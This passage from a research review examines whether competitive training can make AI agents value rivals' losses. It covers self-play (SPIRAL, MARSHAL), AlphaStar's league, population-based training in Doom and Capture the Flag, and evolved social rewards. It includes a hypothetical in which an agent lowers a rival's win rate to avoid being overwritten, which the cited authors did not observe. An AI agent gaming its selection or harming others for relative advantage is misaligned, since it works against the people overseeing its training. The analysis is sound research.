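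They then add a penalty for complexity, such as the energy an animal needs to work out its best response. When there is only one game, this penalty eliminates the evolved preference. Suppose everyone has the stable weight of −1/3 and makes 33.75 units. A firm that makes 33.75 units out of habit does just as well and avoids the penalty. Once such firms are common, a firm's preference no longer affects what its rivals make, and the best reply to 33.75 units is about 28. Only 30 units is a best reply to itself, so the population ends up making 30, the selfish output, out of habit.

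When agents play many different games, a penalty on each separate rule can favour a preference instead. An output that works in one market may be useless in the next, but an agent that weighs its own payoff and others' can work out what to do in each. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' simulations, when the penalty for each game-specific rule was large enough, the population converged on agents that cared about others' payoffs. Whether they became altruistic or spiteful, and how strongly, depended on which games they faced.

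Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's 2007 paper raises another difficulty for evolved spite. It allows every possible preference, not only weights on the other player's payoff, and shows that when players can observe preferences, no population with an inefficient outcome is stable. In the output market, for example, suppose firms make 33.75 units each and earn 759. Mutants could make the same amount against these residents but only 22.5 units against one another. Two mutants who met would then earn 1,012.5 each, so mutants would spread. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that recognising fellow mutants and treating them differently is itself complex, and the disadvantage of that complexity might prevent the mutants from spreading.

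Even where a concern for relative payoff evolves, the models don't show what the individual cares about. Ok and Kockesen (2001), in *Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, start from a desire to hold a better position than one's peers, which is closer to rank-seeking than to spite. A firm that maximises its profit minus its rival's would make 45 units whether it enjoyed the rival's losses or only valued the size of its own lead.

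The models also don't show that the concern is a terminal goal. A selfish individual can behave the same way while others are watching, to build a reputation for toughness wherever this makes others back down. The difference would appear in a final, unobserved meeting in which the rival keeps making 30 units. A selfish firm would also make 30 and earn 900. A firm that valued its lead for its own sake would still make 45, earning 225 less than the selfish firm would but 225 more than its rival.

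## Zero-sum self-play and league training

In chess, whatever one player gains the other loses, so a player who wants to do well and a player who wants the opponent to do badly will choose the same moves. Their play therefore can't reveal which of the two they want, whereas a firm's behavior in a final, unobserved meeting could show whether it values its lead for its own sake. Many of the best-known game-playing programs learned from zero-sum games like this, and researchers have used such games to train language models since at least 2024.

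In self-play, a program learns by playing against current or past copies of itself. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, traces the idea to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers developed in 1992. AlphaGo and AlphaZero later used self-play to reach superhuman strength at board games.

### One round of self-play

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, describe a simple version of the method, which they use to train language models on text games:

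1. The software picks a game. A single network plays both sides, and its prompt tells it which side it is on.
2. The sides take turns until the game ends. Neither receives any reward before then.
3. The winning side gets +1 and the losing side −1. In a draw, both get 0.
4. The algorithm subtracts the average reward that the same side has recently earned in that game. The result is called the advantage.
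5. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative advantage less likely.
6. The next game uses the new weights on both sides, so the opponent changes along with the learner.

The subtraction in step 4 corrects for luck in who moves first. If the first mover earns 0.3 on average, the second mover earns −0.3, so a win worth 1 has an advantage of 0.7 for the first mover and 1.3 for the second. The algorithm therefore strengthens the second mover's winning moves more.

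A learner in self-play can improve a lot without winning more often, because its opponent improves too. Liu and colleagues' model won 52.3% of its games against a slightly earlier copy of itself near the start of training and 50.9% near the end. A model trained against a fixed opponent, one of Google's Gemini models, went from winning no games to winning 62.5%.

### Three goals that lead to the same moves

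In a two-player zero-sum game, if one player's reward is r, the other's is −r. Suppose a player cares about its own reward minus k times its opponent's:

U = r − k(−r) = (1 + k)r

A selfish player has a k of 0, one that maximises relative payoff has a k of 1, and one that mainly wants its opponent to lose has a much larger k. In each case, U is r multiplied by a positive number, so the same moves are best. The same holds for a mild altruist with a k of −0.5, which values its opponent's reward, but less than its own. The best moves change only if the player values its opponent's reward at least as much as its own.

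If a game can't end in a draw, trying to finish ahead leads to the same moves as maximising the average reward, because the player who finishes ahead always gets the +1. Draws create a small difference, because a player that cares only about finishing ahead loses nothing by giving up a safe draw for a chance to win.

More training on such games cannot separate these goals, because every game rewards them equally. The learning process might still favour one for other reasons, such as how easily a network can represent it.

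A third player can pull some of the goals apart. Suppose A has three options in a game where the payoffs still add up to zero:

| A's option | A gets | B gets | C gets | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join B against C | 2 | 3 | −5 | A player that maximises its own payoff |
| Play safe | 1 | 0 | −1 | A player that wants to finish first |
| Attack B | −1 | −4 | 5 | A player that wants B to lose as much as possible |

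If A wanted B and C to do badly in total, it would still choose the first option, because their combined payoff is always the negative of its own. The game can therefore reveal rank-seeking or a grudge against one rival, but it can't distinguish selfishness from ill will towards everyone else.

General-sum games can reveal that distinction. If one player can give up 1 point to make the other lose 3, a selfish player will refuse, but a player with k above 1/3 will accept because it values the other's loss at more than 1 point.

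### The reward and the margin of victory

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Its reward depended only on whether it won, so a 20-point win would have earned the same, and AlphaGo could give up points to make a win slightly safer.

KataGo, a later Go program, learned from a different reward. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains that, unlike most other Go programs that learn by self-play, KataGo also tries to increase its margin, which makes it more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. If x is its final lead in points, its utility is:

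sign(x) + c × f((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, b is the width of the board, x₀ is the margin the program predicts when it starts considering a move, and f is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Extra points therefore count most near the predicted margin. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that.

Even at the higher weight, the second term can't add or subtract more than 0.5, so any win is worth more than any loss. But KataGo may take a small risk to win by more. Suppose a safe move guarantees a narrow win worth 1, while a bolder move leads to a big win worth 1.2 in 95% of games and a big loss worth −1.2 in the other 5%. The bolder move is worth 1.08 on average, so KataGo would choose it. AlphaGo is rewarded only for winning, so it would choose the safe move, which would be worth 1 compared with 0.9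 for the bolder move.

Both programs learned by playing the same game against themselves, and both had to beat their opponents. They treat the margin differently because their exact rewards differ. Under both rewards, gaining a point of territory counts the same as depriving the opponent of one.

### Why beating a copy is not natural selection

The winner and loser of a self-play game are the same network. After the game, the algorithm updates that network's weights using the experience of both sides. Unlike in evolution, no competitor dies or reproduces, so none takes another's place.

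Suppose two copies of an agent play the game in which one side can give up 1 point to make the other lose 3, and each side's reward is its own score. If the average score is 10, the side that gives up the point scores 9. Its advantage is −1, so the algorithm makes the move less likely. But the move also puts that side 2 points ahead of its opponent, so a process that copied the higher scorer of each pair would spread it, and self-play would reinforce it if the reward were relative payoff.

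Self-play can still reinforce moves that harm the other side if they benefit the side making them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, note that the average reward of the two sides in a zero-sum game is always zero, so an algorithm could not improve it. *GAMESMITH* instead treats each side in turn as the learner and the other side's moves as part of the environment. In a general-sum game, training this way will reinforce a move that earns the learner 1 point and lowers the other side's score by 3, even though their combined score falls by 2. An algorithm that maximised the combined score would discourage the move.

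The average in step 4 can also introduce a comparison group. If the algorithm pools both sides' results, the average covers G results, including the opponent's result in the same game. Lowering the opponent's reward then lowers the average, which improves the learner's result relative to it. This is equivalent to placing a weight of −1/(G − 1) on the opponent's reward, the same weight that maximises relative payoff in a group of G competitors. With 128 results, the weight is only about −0.008.

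In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) start from a method that pools both sides' results into one average, but then calculate a separate average for each side, as Liu and colleagues do, because first and second movers can expect different rewards. Separate averages also remove the small incentive to harm the opponent that pooling creates. That incentive would matter only in general-sum games, since in zero-sum games the opponent's loss is already the learner's gain.

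### AlphaStar's league

Plain self-play can cycle through strategies, as an imitator can in rock-paper-scissors. Each version beats the last, but the program loses the ability to beat older ones. StarCraft II, in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, has many strategies that beat one another in cycles.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, developed league training to deal with this problem. Every agent in the league first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. The agents then learned from games against one another, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. From time to time, the system saved a copy of an agent as a "player" whose weights stayed fixed. The league created almost 900 of these players.

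An older remedy for cycles, fictitious self-play, has the learner play all past versions equally often. Vinyals and colleagues found that this wasted many games on opponents that the learner already beat almost every time. They instead chose opponents according to the learner's record against them. If A is the learner, the chance that it will face past player B is:

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C])

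The sum covers all the past players that A could face, and f sets how much each win rate counts. The standard choice is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours the opponents that A finds hardest to beat, more strongly for larger p. Another choice, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents close to A's own level. With three past players and a p of 1, A's games would divide as follows:

| A's win rate against the past player | Fictitious self-play | Hardest opponents, 1 − x | Closest opponents, x(1 − x) |
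|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 32% |

The league had three kinds of agents, which differed mainly in whom they played and whether the system reset them to their original imitation-trained weights. The three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, would eventually face human players. They spent 35% of their games on self-play, 50% on past players of every kind and 15% mostly on past main agents that they could no longer beat. They also received extra reward for following strategies taken from human games.

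Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and six league exploiters for weaknesses shared by the whole league. Vinyals and colleagues write that the main exploiters played only the current main agents, but *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) reports that they also played earlier versions. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes when each kind of agent added a player to the league and what then happened to its weights.

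| Role | What winning means | When the league saves a copy | What happens to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Beating itself and all kinds of past players | At regular intervals | It keeps its weights |
| Main exploiter | Beating the main agents | After a high win rate or a set amount of training | It returns to the imitation-trained weights |
| League exploiter | Beating past players from the whole league | After a high win rate | It may return to the imitation-trained weights |

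Each role earns reward when its opponent loses, but no agent keeps its place by eliminating another. A main agent stays in the league whether it wins or loses. Past players also stay, although the standard formula for choosing opponents stops matching a main agent with any player it beats every time.

An exploiter's wins affect what the league saves, but the saved copy stops learning and the exploiter itself is usually reset. A successful attacker in evolution would leave more descendants, whereas in the league its line ends and the main agent it beat benefits. The main agent can practise against the saved copy until it learns to defend itself.

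DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player improve by exposing flaws. This comparison describes the designers' purpose. An exploiter gets no reward when the main agent improves, and will probably win less often as a result. The main exploiters' performance did fall during training. Resets also erase whatever an exploiter has learned to pursue. Any lasting goal would more likely develop in the main agents, which trained for 44 days without a reset.

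In smaller test runs, adding exploiters made the main agents stronger. With main agents alone, the best rating was 1,540 on the Elo scale, which estimates a player's strength from its wins and losses. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Another test supported including past players in training. Agents trained by plain self-play were rated 1,519, almost as high as those trained with a mixture of self-play and past players, but they won an average of only 46% of games against their most difficult past version, compared with 71% for the mixture.

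In 2019, the final agents ranked above 99.8% of the human players on the official server. Much of the later work has tried to run leagues with fewer resources or use them elsewhere. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that when its developers rebuilt the league with less computing power, one training period for the exploiters took more than ten days. When they shortened the period, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) builds on the same three roles and aims to use less data, and *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) applies league training to simulated football.

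*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a pool that works more like natural selection. A language model writes programs that play a game, such as a sumo contest between robots. A new program enters the main pool only if it wins more than 60% of its games against the programs already there. The model then builds the next program from the three programs in the pool with the highest Elo ratings.

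When two programs with equal ratings meet, the winner typically gains 16 points and the other loses 16. Defeating a close rival can therefore decide which of the two shapes the next generation. The programs pass on their code, while the language model's weights stay the same. The prompt tells the model to "ensure opponents go out of bounds", so the aim of making opponents lose comes from the instructions as well as from selection.

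### Language models that play themselves

Researchers who train language models by self-play have mostly wanted to improve the models' reasoning. Games supply unlimited practice, and software can check who won without human graders. In June 2025, Liu and colleagues trained several models on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker (a simplified form of poker) and a simple trading game. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model reached 39.7. Gains varied widely between models, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only from 23.9 to 25.9.

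Liu and colleagues also used another language model to look for three patterns of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 answers to mathematics problems. Case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games late in training and 71% of the answers, which suggests that this pattern carried over to mathematics. One model's reasoning during a poker game included the idea that a bet might exploit its opponent's habits. Such reasoning is useful to any player trying to win, whether or not the opponent's loss matters to that player.

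In October 2025, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn Poker, as well as a cooperative card game, Mini Hanabi, in which both players earn a point whenever either plays a card correctly. They first called the method MARS and later renamed it MARSHAL.

A shared reward rules out some goals that are compatible with good play in zero-sum games. If both players receive r, a player that subtracts k times its partner's reward from its own has a utility of (1 − k)r. If k is 1, the player has no reason to play well, and if k is larger, it would sabotage the game. Training on both kinds of game therefore works against caring only about relative payoff. However, any k between −1 and 1 leads to the best moves in both kinds, so a player could still value its opponent's loss half as much as its own gain. A model might also learn to pursue a different goal in each game.

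The model that trained on all three games improved by 28.7% at a larger poker game and 22.9% at a harder version of Hanabi. Yuan and colleagues then placed it in two systems in which several copies of a model answer questions together. Its average score rose from 72.5 to 76.0 in a debate system and from 79.1 to 82.2 in a cooperative one. The largest gain was 10 points on a mathematics competition with 30 problems, or three more correct answers.

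Competitive training did not make the models worse at working together. A model that trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe also improved at Mini Hanabi, and one that trained only on Kuhn Poker scored as high in the cooperative system as one that trained only on Mini Hanabi (81.5). Yuan and colleagues also found that the trained model ignored other agents or drifted from the task less often. These results measure the ability to cooperate, which a model could have without placing any value on what its partner gains.

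*Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, May 2026) uses three games with free conversation. In the first, each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. In the second, players trade five resources that they value differently. In the third, they divide a fixed sum, usually $2, while following secret instructions.

Trading and bargaining are normally general-sum because a deal can benefit both sides. Wang and colleagues make them zero-sum by basing the reward only on who ends up with more. That player gets +1 and the other gets −1, and both get 0 if they tie or run out of turns before agreeing. An even split of $2 therefore earns the same reward as no deal, and a player who accepts 99 cents of it gets −1. This trains players to refuse the 99 cents, which they would accept if they were maximizing money.

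These games separate the goal of gaining more from that of finishing ahead, and the training rewards finishing ahead. But they don't separate rank-seeking from spite. The simpler trading game that Liu and colleagues used has the same kind of win-or-lose reward.

Wang and colleagues found that training on such games often stalled because almost every match ended the same way. When nearly all rewards equal the average, the advantages shrink to zero and the model stops learning. They attribute the uniform outcomes to models settling into similar behaviour too early. The scoring may also contribute, since a capable bargainer has no reason to accept less than half, so two capable bargainers will often draw.

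DEPT, a dual-scale evolutionary method for stalled training, keeps two running averages of each side's reward, one that responds quickly to recent games and one that changes slowly. If the two averages are close and most matches have the same result, DEPT treats training as stalled. It then compares rewards from the common result with the highest value the fast average has reached, and rewards from rare results with the lowest, which makes the common result less likely. When most matches are draws, this discourages even splits as well as failed negotiations.

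The method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average win rate against three commercial models to 56.7% in the secret-word game (compared with 45.9% for the best competing method), 32.4% in trading (20.7%) and 34.1% in bargaining (27.9%). The model's average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 31.1 to 38.7. Liu and colleagues' method raised it only to 34.7, a much smaller gain than they had reported, but Wang and colleagues trained each model on a single game and used different games from Liu and colleagues.

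In October 2026, Li and colleagues increased the number of games. A language model wrote new rules within fixed templates, and automatic tests checked whether each game worked as described. This produced 26 new games and, with the three original SPIRAL games, 336 variants. Qwen3-4B-Base first learned from games that a larger model played against itself, then from its own self-play. Its average on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5 to 62.5 in the first stage and to 64.9 in the second.

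Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating a stronger player, and self-play added only 2.4 points. Competition itself also contributed little to the first stage, since the average reached 60.8 when the larger model supplied the same amount of reasoning material without games.

These four projects mainly report win rates, game scores and reasoning scores. None reports whether a trained model would give up something to lower another's payoff, or would accept a deal that left both sides better off but the other side ahead. Li and colleagues' larger collection of games would not settle the question either, because their templates make all 336 variants zero-sum, including those about trading. In each variant, a policy of raising one's own payoff earns the same reward as a policy of lowering the opponent's.

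## Population-based reinforcement learning

Unlike self-play and AlphaStar's league, population-based training (PBT) lets an agent replace one it outperforms. It trains many agents side by side and periodically overwrites the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) as a way to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that the learning algorithm doesn't adjust itself, such as how far each update moves a network's weights.

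### Train, compare, overwrite, perturb

Good hyperparameters are hard to pick in advance, and the best values often change during training. PBT searches for them within a single training run:

1. Each member of the population starts with its own weights and hyperparameters and trains by ordinary gradient updates.
2. From time to time, the system measures each member's performance. This measure can differ from the one that the updates improve. For a translation model, for example, PBT can select on a standard score of translation quality that gradient updates usually can't improve directly.
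3. Once a member has trained for long enough since its last change, the system compares it with others. If it is doing worse, it drops its own weights and hyperparameters and copies those of a better member.
4. The system alters the copied hyperparameters, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

Jaderberg and colleagues tried several rules for step 3. Under truncation selection, a member in the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%. In a binary tournament, each member picks another at random and copies it if the other has a higher score. Under a more cautious rule, each member also picks another at random, but copies it only if a statistical test on each one's last ten results favours the other.

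All of these are versions of the copy-the-best rule that Vega Redondo's firms follow, with changes to hyperparameters in place of the firms' occasional experiments. PBT copies much more than the firms do, since an overwritten agent receives everything the stronger network has learned, while a firm copies only its rival's output, a single number. If training had given the stronger network a goal, the copy would have it too. Between copying steps, each agent learns from its own reward, so PBT combines the individual and social learning that were separate in Vriend's experiment.

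The balance between learning and selection depends on how often agents copy one another. *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (2024) models agents that learn by trial and error while others die and are replaced by the offspring of successful agents. If an agent's chance of dying in each round is r, it learns for 1/r rounds on average. Its behaviour therefore depends mostly on learning when r is low and mostly on selection when r is high. In DeepMind's 2017 game experiments, each agent trained for between 1 and 10 million steps before it could copy another, which gave it a lot of time to learn.

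Copying can still produce most of the improvement, as it did in a toy problem with two members in which the weaker copied the stronger after every four updates. Altering the hyperparameters added only a little. When an agent happens to discover something useful, copying also soon spreads it to the rest of the population.

### When the compared agents can meet

In the 2017 experiments, the agents in a population did not interact. In one experiment, 40 agents trained separately on a set of three-dimensional game levels, and PBT raised their final performance from 93% to 106% of the human level. An agent could be replaced even while it was improving, if others improved faster. But nothing it did could lower another agent's score, so selection could not favour harming others, even in a population of two. Populations of ten or fewer had more variable and often worse results because they had too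 little variety.

The 2017 paper also applied PBT to populations in which each member contains two competing networks. A generative adversarial network trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which tries to distinguish them from real ones. PBT scored each pair by the quality of its images and copied both networks together. A discriminator that ruined its own generator's images would have lowered the pair's score, making both networks more likely to be overwritten. Selection therefore favours harming a training opponent only if it compares the opponents with each other.

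In *Sample Factory*, Petrenko, Huang and colleagues (2020) used PBT to train populations of eight agents to play the shooting game Doom, with and without contact between the agents being compared. In one experiment, the agents fought scripted opponents and soon won every match, so PBT selected them by their total number of kills. The opponents were not members of the population, so shooting them did nothing to the other seven agents.

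In the other experiment, the eight agents fought duels against each other. PBT gave an agent 1 for outscoring its opponent and 0 otherwise. Every 5 million frames, the system altered the hyperparameters of the bottom 70% of agents, including their reward weights. If an agent's win rate was less than half the best agent's, it also received the best agent's network and settings.

Under this rule, an agent can avoid being overwritten by lowering the best agent's win rate. Suppose the best agent wins 80% of its duels and another wins 39%, just below the threshold of 40%, so the second agent will be overwritten. If it turns some of its defeats by the best agent into draws, it gains no wins, but the best agent's win rate might fall to 77%. The threshold would then be 38.5%, and the second agent would survive. Petrenko and colleagues do not report any such behaviour.

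Training in duels produced better players. In 100 matches between the best agent from each population, the one trained in duels won 78, lost 3 and drew 19. The other had adapted too closely to its scripted opponents. Developers therefore have a good reason to let the agents they compare play each other, even though the agents can then lower each other's scores.

In a general-sum game, the dilution rule predicts when harming another agent will be advantageous on average. But truncation selection depends on which agents fall below a cut-off, so it can reward harm that the rule predicts will be disadvantageous. Suppose a system overwrites the two lowest of ten agents. The agent in ninth place has 9 points and the one above it has 10. If the ninth gives up 1 point to make the eighth lose 3, they finish with 8 and 7, and the system overwrites the former eighth instead. The attacker's payoff has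 fallen by about 0.67 relative to the average of the other nine, but it has avoided being overwritten. It would still have been overwritten if it had given up the point to attack the leader instead of the agent just above the cut-off.

### How selection rewrote the rewards in Capture the Flag

PBT can adjust what agents learn from as well as how they learn. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their own base after a delay.

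Each agent takes 4,500 actions in a match. When the only reward was the final result, agents learned nothing, because a single win or loss said too little about which actions had helped. The researchers therefore gave each agent an internal reward for 13 kinds of event and let PBT adjust how much each event counted. This produces two objectives:

J_inner = E[Σₜ γᵗ w(ρₜ)]

J_outer = P(the agent's team wins)

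Here ρₜ is the event at step t, w(ρₜ) is the agent's internal reward for it, and γ, which was 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's network to increase J_inner, while PBT adjusts the reward table w and the hyperparameters to increase J_outer.

The arrangement closely resembles the indirect evolutionary approach in economics, where preferences spread according to the material payoffs of the behaviour they produce. Here, internal rewards spread according to the win rates of the agents trained on them. One difference is that an agent copies another's network and rewards together, so a poor set of rewards can spread because it belongs to a skilled agent.

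For each match, the system drew one agent at random and three others of similar skill, then divided them at random into two teams of two. An agent's teammate was therefore also its rival for a place in the population, but sabotaging the teammate would have been pointless. The system estimated a team's strength by adding its players' ratings, so a defeat lowered both teammates' ratings and raised those of their opponents.

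The system periodically paired each agent with another and used their ratings to estimate how often a team of two copies of one would beat a team of two copies of the other. The paper's supplement says an agent copied the other if its estimated chance of winning was "less than 70%". Read literally, this means an agent with a 60% chance of winning could copy its weaker rival. But the same sentence refers to "the losing agent" copying "the better agent", so the weaker agent probably copied the stronger only if the stronger had an estimated chance of at least 70%, which corresponds to a lead of about 74 rating points. The sentence could also mean that the weaker agent always copied the stronger.

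After copying, each inherited value had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. The agent then had to play 1,000 games before it could change again. The designers chose in advance which events would bring a reward and which a penalty, and only the starting size of each reward or penalty was random. The table compares their choices with Quake's usual points.

| Event | Internal reward | Quake's points |
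|---|---|---|
| The agent captures, picks up or returns a flag | Positive | 6, 1, 1 |
| Its teammate captures, picks up or returns a flag | Positive | 5, 0, 0 |
| The agent tags an opponent with or without a flag | Positive | 2, 1 |
| An opponent tags the agent with or without a flag | Negative | 0, 0 |
| The opponents capture, pick up or return a flag | Negative | 0, 0, 0 |

Because changing a reward weight up or down by 20% never changes its sign, selection could not turn a penalty for the opponents' success into a reward, or the reverse, but it could determine the size of the penalty. The weight on picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. Agents spent more time defending their own base towards the end of training, which Jaderberg and colleagues connect to the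 larger penalty.

Selection for winning thus strengthened a negative weight on rivals' success. In this game, every opposing capture directly reduces the agent's chance of winning, so the heavier penalty may simply have led agents to defend. We can't tell from this result whether selection would also have favoured harming rivals when doing so left the agent itself with less. The weights also don't establish what goals the agents learned, since a network may learn to pursue something other than its reward.

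Much of what the agents had learned in order to win was still useful in a test without opponents, which counted how many flags two copies of an agent could collect in a match. Agents of the same design averaged 23 flags if PBT had evolved their rewards and 14 if they had learned from Quake's fixed points. The full agent, which also had a network that worked on two timescales, averaged 37, close to the 44 of a version that trained only on this task.

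A team of two full agents also captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a team of two human players. After six hours of practice, two professional game testers found a reliable way to beat the agents on one fixed map, but they won only 25% of games when the map changed every time.

### Evolving a response to other players' rewards

In Capture the Flag, the internal rewards were for events in the game. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let agents evolve a response to the rewards of other players. The DeepMind team used a population of 50 agents, with five in each game, and two general-sum games in which everyone loses if each player pursues only immediate gain:

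- In Cleanup, players earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples stop growing if waste fills a nearby water supply. Cleaning it earns nothing and takes time away from the apples.
- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and not at all once players have stripped an area.

Players in both games can tag each other, which takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the target. The researchers included tagging so that players could punish those who exploited the others, but it also lets players harm a competitor at unusually little loss to themselves.

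Each agent learned from its own points plus an added reward, which came from a small network:

u = v₁ max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

The list f contains the recent points of all five players, with older points counting for progressively less. The numbers v, w and b evolve. For example, if the weights in w₁ are positive, an agent gains reward when others do well if v₁ is positive and loses reward if v₁ is negative. Mutations added or subtracted 0.1, so these numbers could change sign, unlike the rewards in Capture the Flag.

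The added reward affected what agents learned, but PBT compared agents only by a running average of their points. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of evolving the reward networks with ordinary PBT, which had no reward networks.

| Arrangement | Who plays together | What a reward network's spread depends on | Total points in Cleanup | Total points in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward network | Random agents | – | About 0 | About 400 |
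| Individual networks | Random agents | The agent's own points | No better | Moderately better |
| Individual networks, assortative | Agents that cooperate to a similar degree | The agent's own points | Very high | Very high |
| One network shared by all five | Random agents | The five players' total points | Very high | Very high |

In Harvest, five players get 400 points if they all take apples as fast as they can. Individual reward networks improved little on this because an agent that held back left more apples for opponents who might not hold back themselves. Assortative matching, which groups cooperators together, solved that problem, but only when the agents also had reward networks. Without them, it did no better than ordinary PBT.

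In the shared arrangement, the reward networks formed a separate population. All five players in a match used the same reward network, which was scored by their combined points, while each player's own network still competed on individual points. This worked as well as assortative matching without requiring a reliable signal of which players were cooperative. Each match also paired a reward network with different players, so it could not spread merely because it belonged to a skilled one.

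In Harvest, players tagged each other more often when they had individual reward networks than when they shared a network based on recent points. Tagging was much less common in Cleanup. The difference in Harvest may not be due to competition between individuals, because tagging was also more common with a second type of shared network, which used the points players expected to receive. Networks of this second type spread by raising the group's total, which each tag lowered by 51. Their learning was less stable, so some of the tagging may have come from poor learning.

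The dilution rule also gives little reason to expect selection for tagging here. Wang and colleagues do not make this calculation or test for spite, but their numbers allow a rough estimate. A tagger gives up 1 point to take 50 from one of the 49 other agents in the population, so its advantage over their average is:

50/49 − 1 ≈ 0.02

That is almost nothing beside the roughly 80 apples that each player collects in Harvest when the total is 400. In a population of 51 the advantage would be zero. If the system had instead compared each agent only with the four others in its match, the advantage would have been:

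50/4 − 1 = 11.5

The same tag would then have benefited the tagger more than 500 times as much. The system would have compared different agents, but the game and the number of agents in training would have been the same. A team that copied the best player of each match, perhaps because the scores were easy to collect that way, could unintentionally create strong selection for tagging.

Selection among all 50 might still have produced some taggers by chance. An agent would find a tag worthwhile if it valued each point its target lost at more than 0.02 of a point of its own, so even a slight dislike of others' success could be enough. But Wang and colleagues examine the evolved weights of only the shared networks, so tagging by agents with individual networks could reflect such a dislike, an attempt at punishment or a failure to learn that tagging wasted points.

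In Cleanup, one of the shared network's two output weights, v₁ and v₂, ended up close to zero, and the agents apparently learned well if they found others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large and one was negative. A network like this can reward an agent for others' gains up to a certain level and penalise it for gains above that. Wang and colleagues suggest that Harvest needed this more complicated response to keep players from taking too many apples. This negative response to others' success evolved because it helped the group, so it isn't evidence that selection for individual success favours spite.

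### Kinship rewards and newer populations

Since the two DeepMind projects, much of the work on concern for others has specified that concern instead of letting it evolve. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), a review of DeepMind's research, describes agents given different social value orientations, the trait psychologists measure by asking people to divide points between themselves and others. Mixing orientations led to a wide variety of behaviour. In other work the review describes, agents learned to share their rewards, which left each agent and the whole group better off in several games.

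Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, based agents' concern for each other on Hamilton's idea that helping relatives also helps one's own genes. Each agent has a genotype, a short list of numbers, and its reward is its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff weighted by similarity:

rᵢ* = rᵢ + Σⱼ h(i, j) rⱼ

The weight h is the share of positions at which the two genotypes match. An agent with the genotype 1, 1, 1, 1 therefore counts three quarters of the payoff of an agent with 1, 1, 1, 0. If cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, cooperating is worthwhile for the agent whenever hb is greater than c, which is Hamilton's rule with similarity in place of relatedness.

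In the first experiment, 64 agents, one for each possible genotype of six two-valued genes, learned separately how to treat each opponent. They came to cooperate with the opponents for which the rule predicted cooperation. In the second experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart, but they mostly met others with the same genotype. Cooperation was more common when groups had few links with each other and when helping was more valuable.

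The agreement with Hamilton's rule follows almost directly from the reward. It confirms that the agents learned to maximise their reward, but it doesn't show that selection would create such a reward, since none of the agents reproduced or died. They also didn't compete for places, and in Taylor's models this competition cancels the benefit of helping neighbours.

Rosseau and colleagues describe their rewards as allowing anything from full adversity to full cooperation, but h cannot fall below zero. At worst, an agent is indifferent to a stranger's payoff. Biologists measure relatedness against the population average, which gives a different answer. In the population of 64, the average similarity is one half, so the formula that Patel and colleagues use for relatedness becomes:

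R = (h − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 2h − 1

An opponent that shares two of the six genes has an h of about 0.33 but a relatedness of −0.33. An agent whose reward used R would give up 1 point if doing so made that opponent lose more than 3. A designer trying to copy biology more faithfully could therefore build spite into the reward by accident.

Rosseau and colleagues plan to test their rewards in a larger world with limited food, where agents reproduce and mutate. They expect conflict to arise there even though no weight in the rewards is negative, because food that goes to a distant relative cannot go to a close one. An agent might then attack others only to feed its kin.

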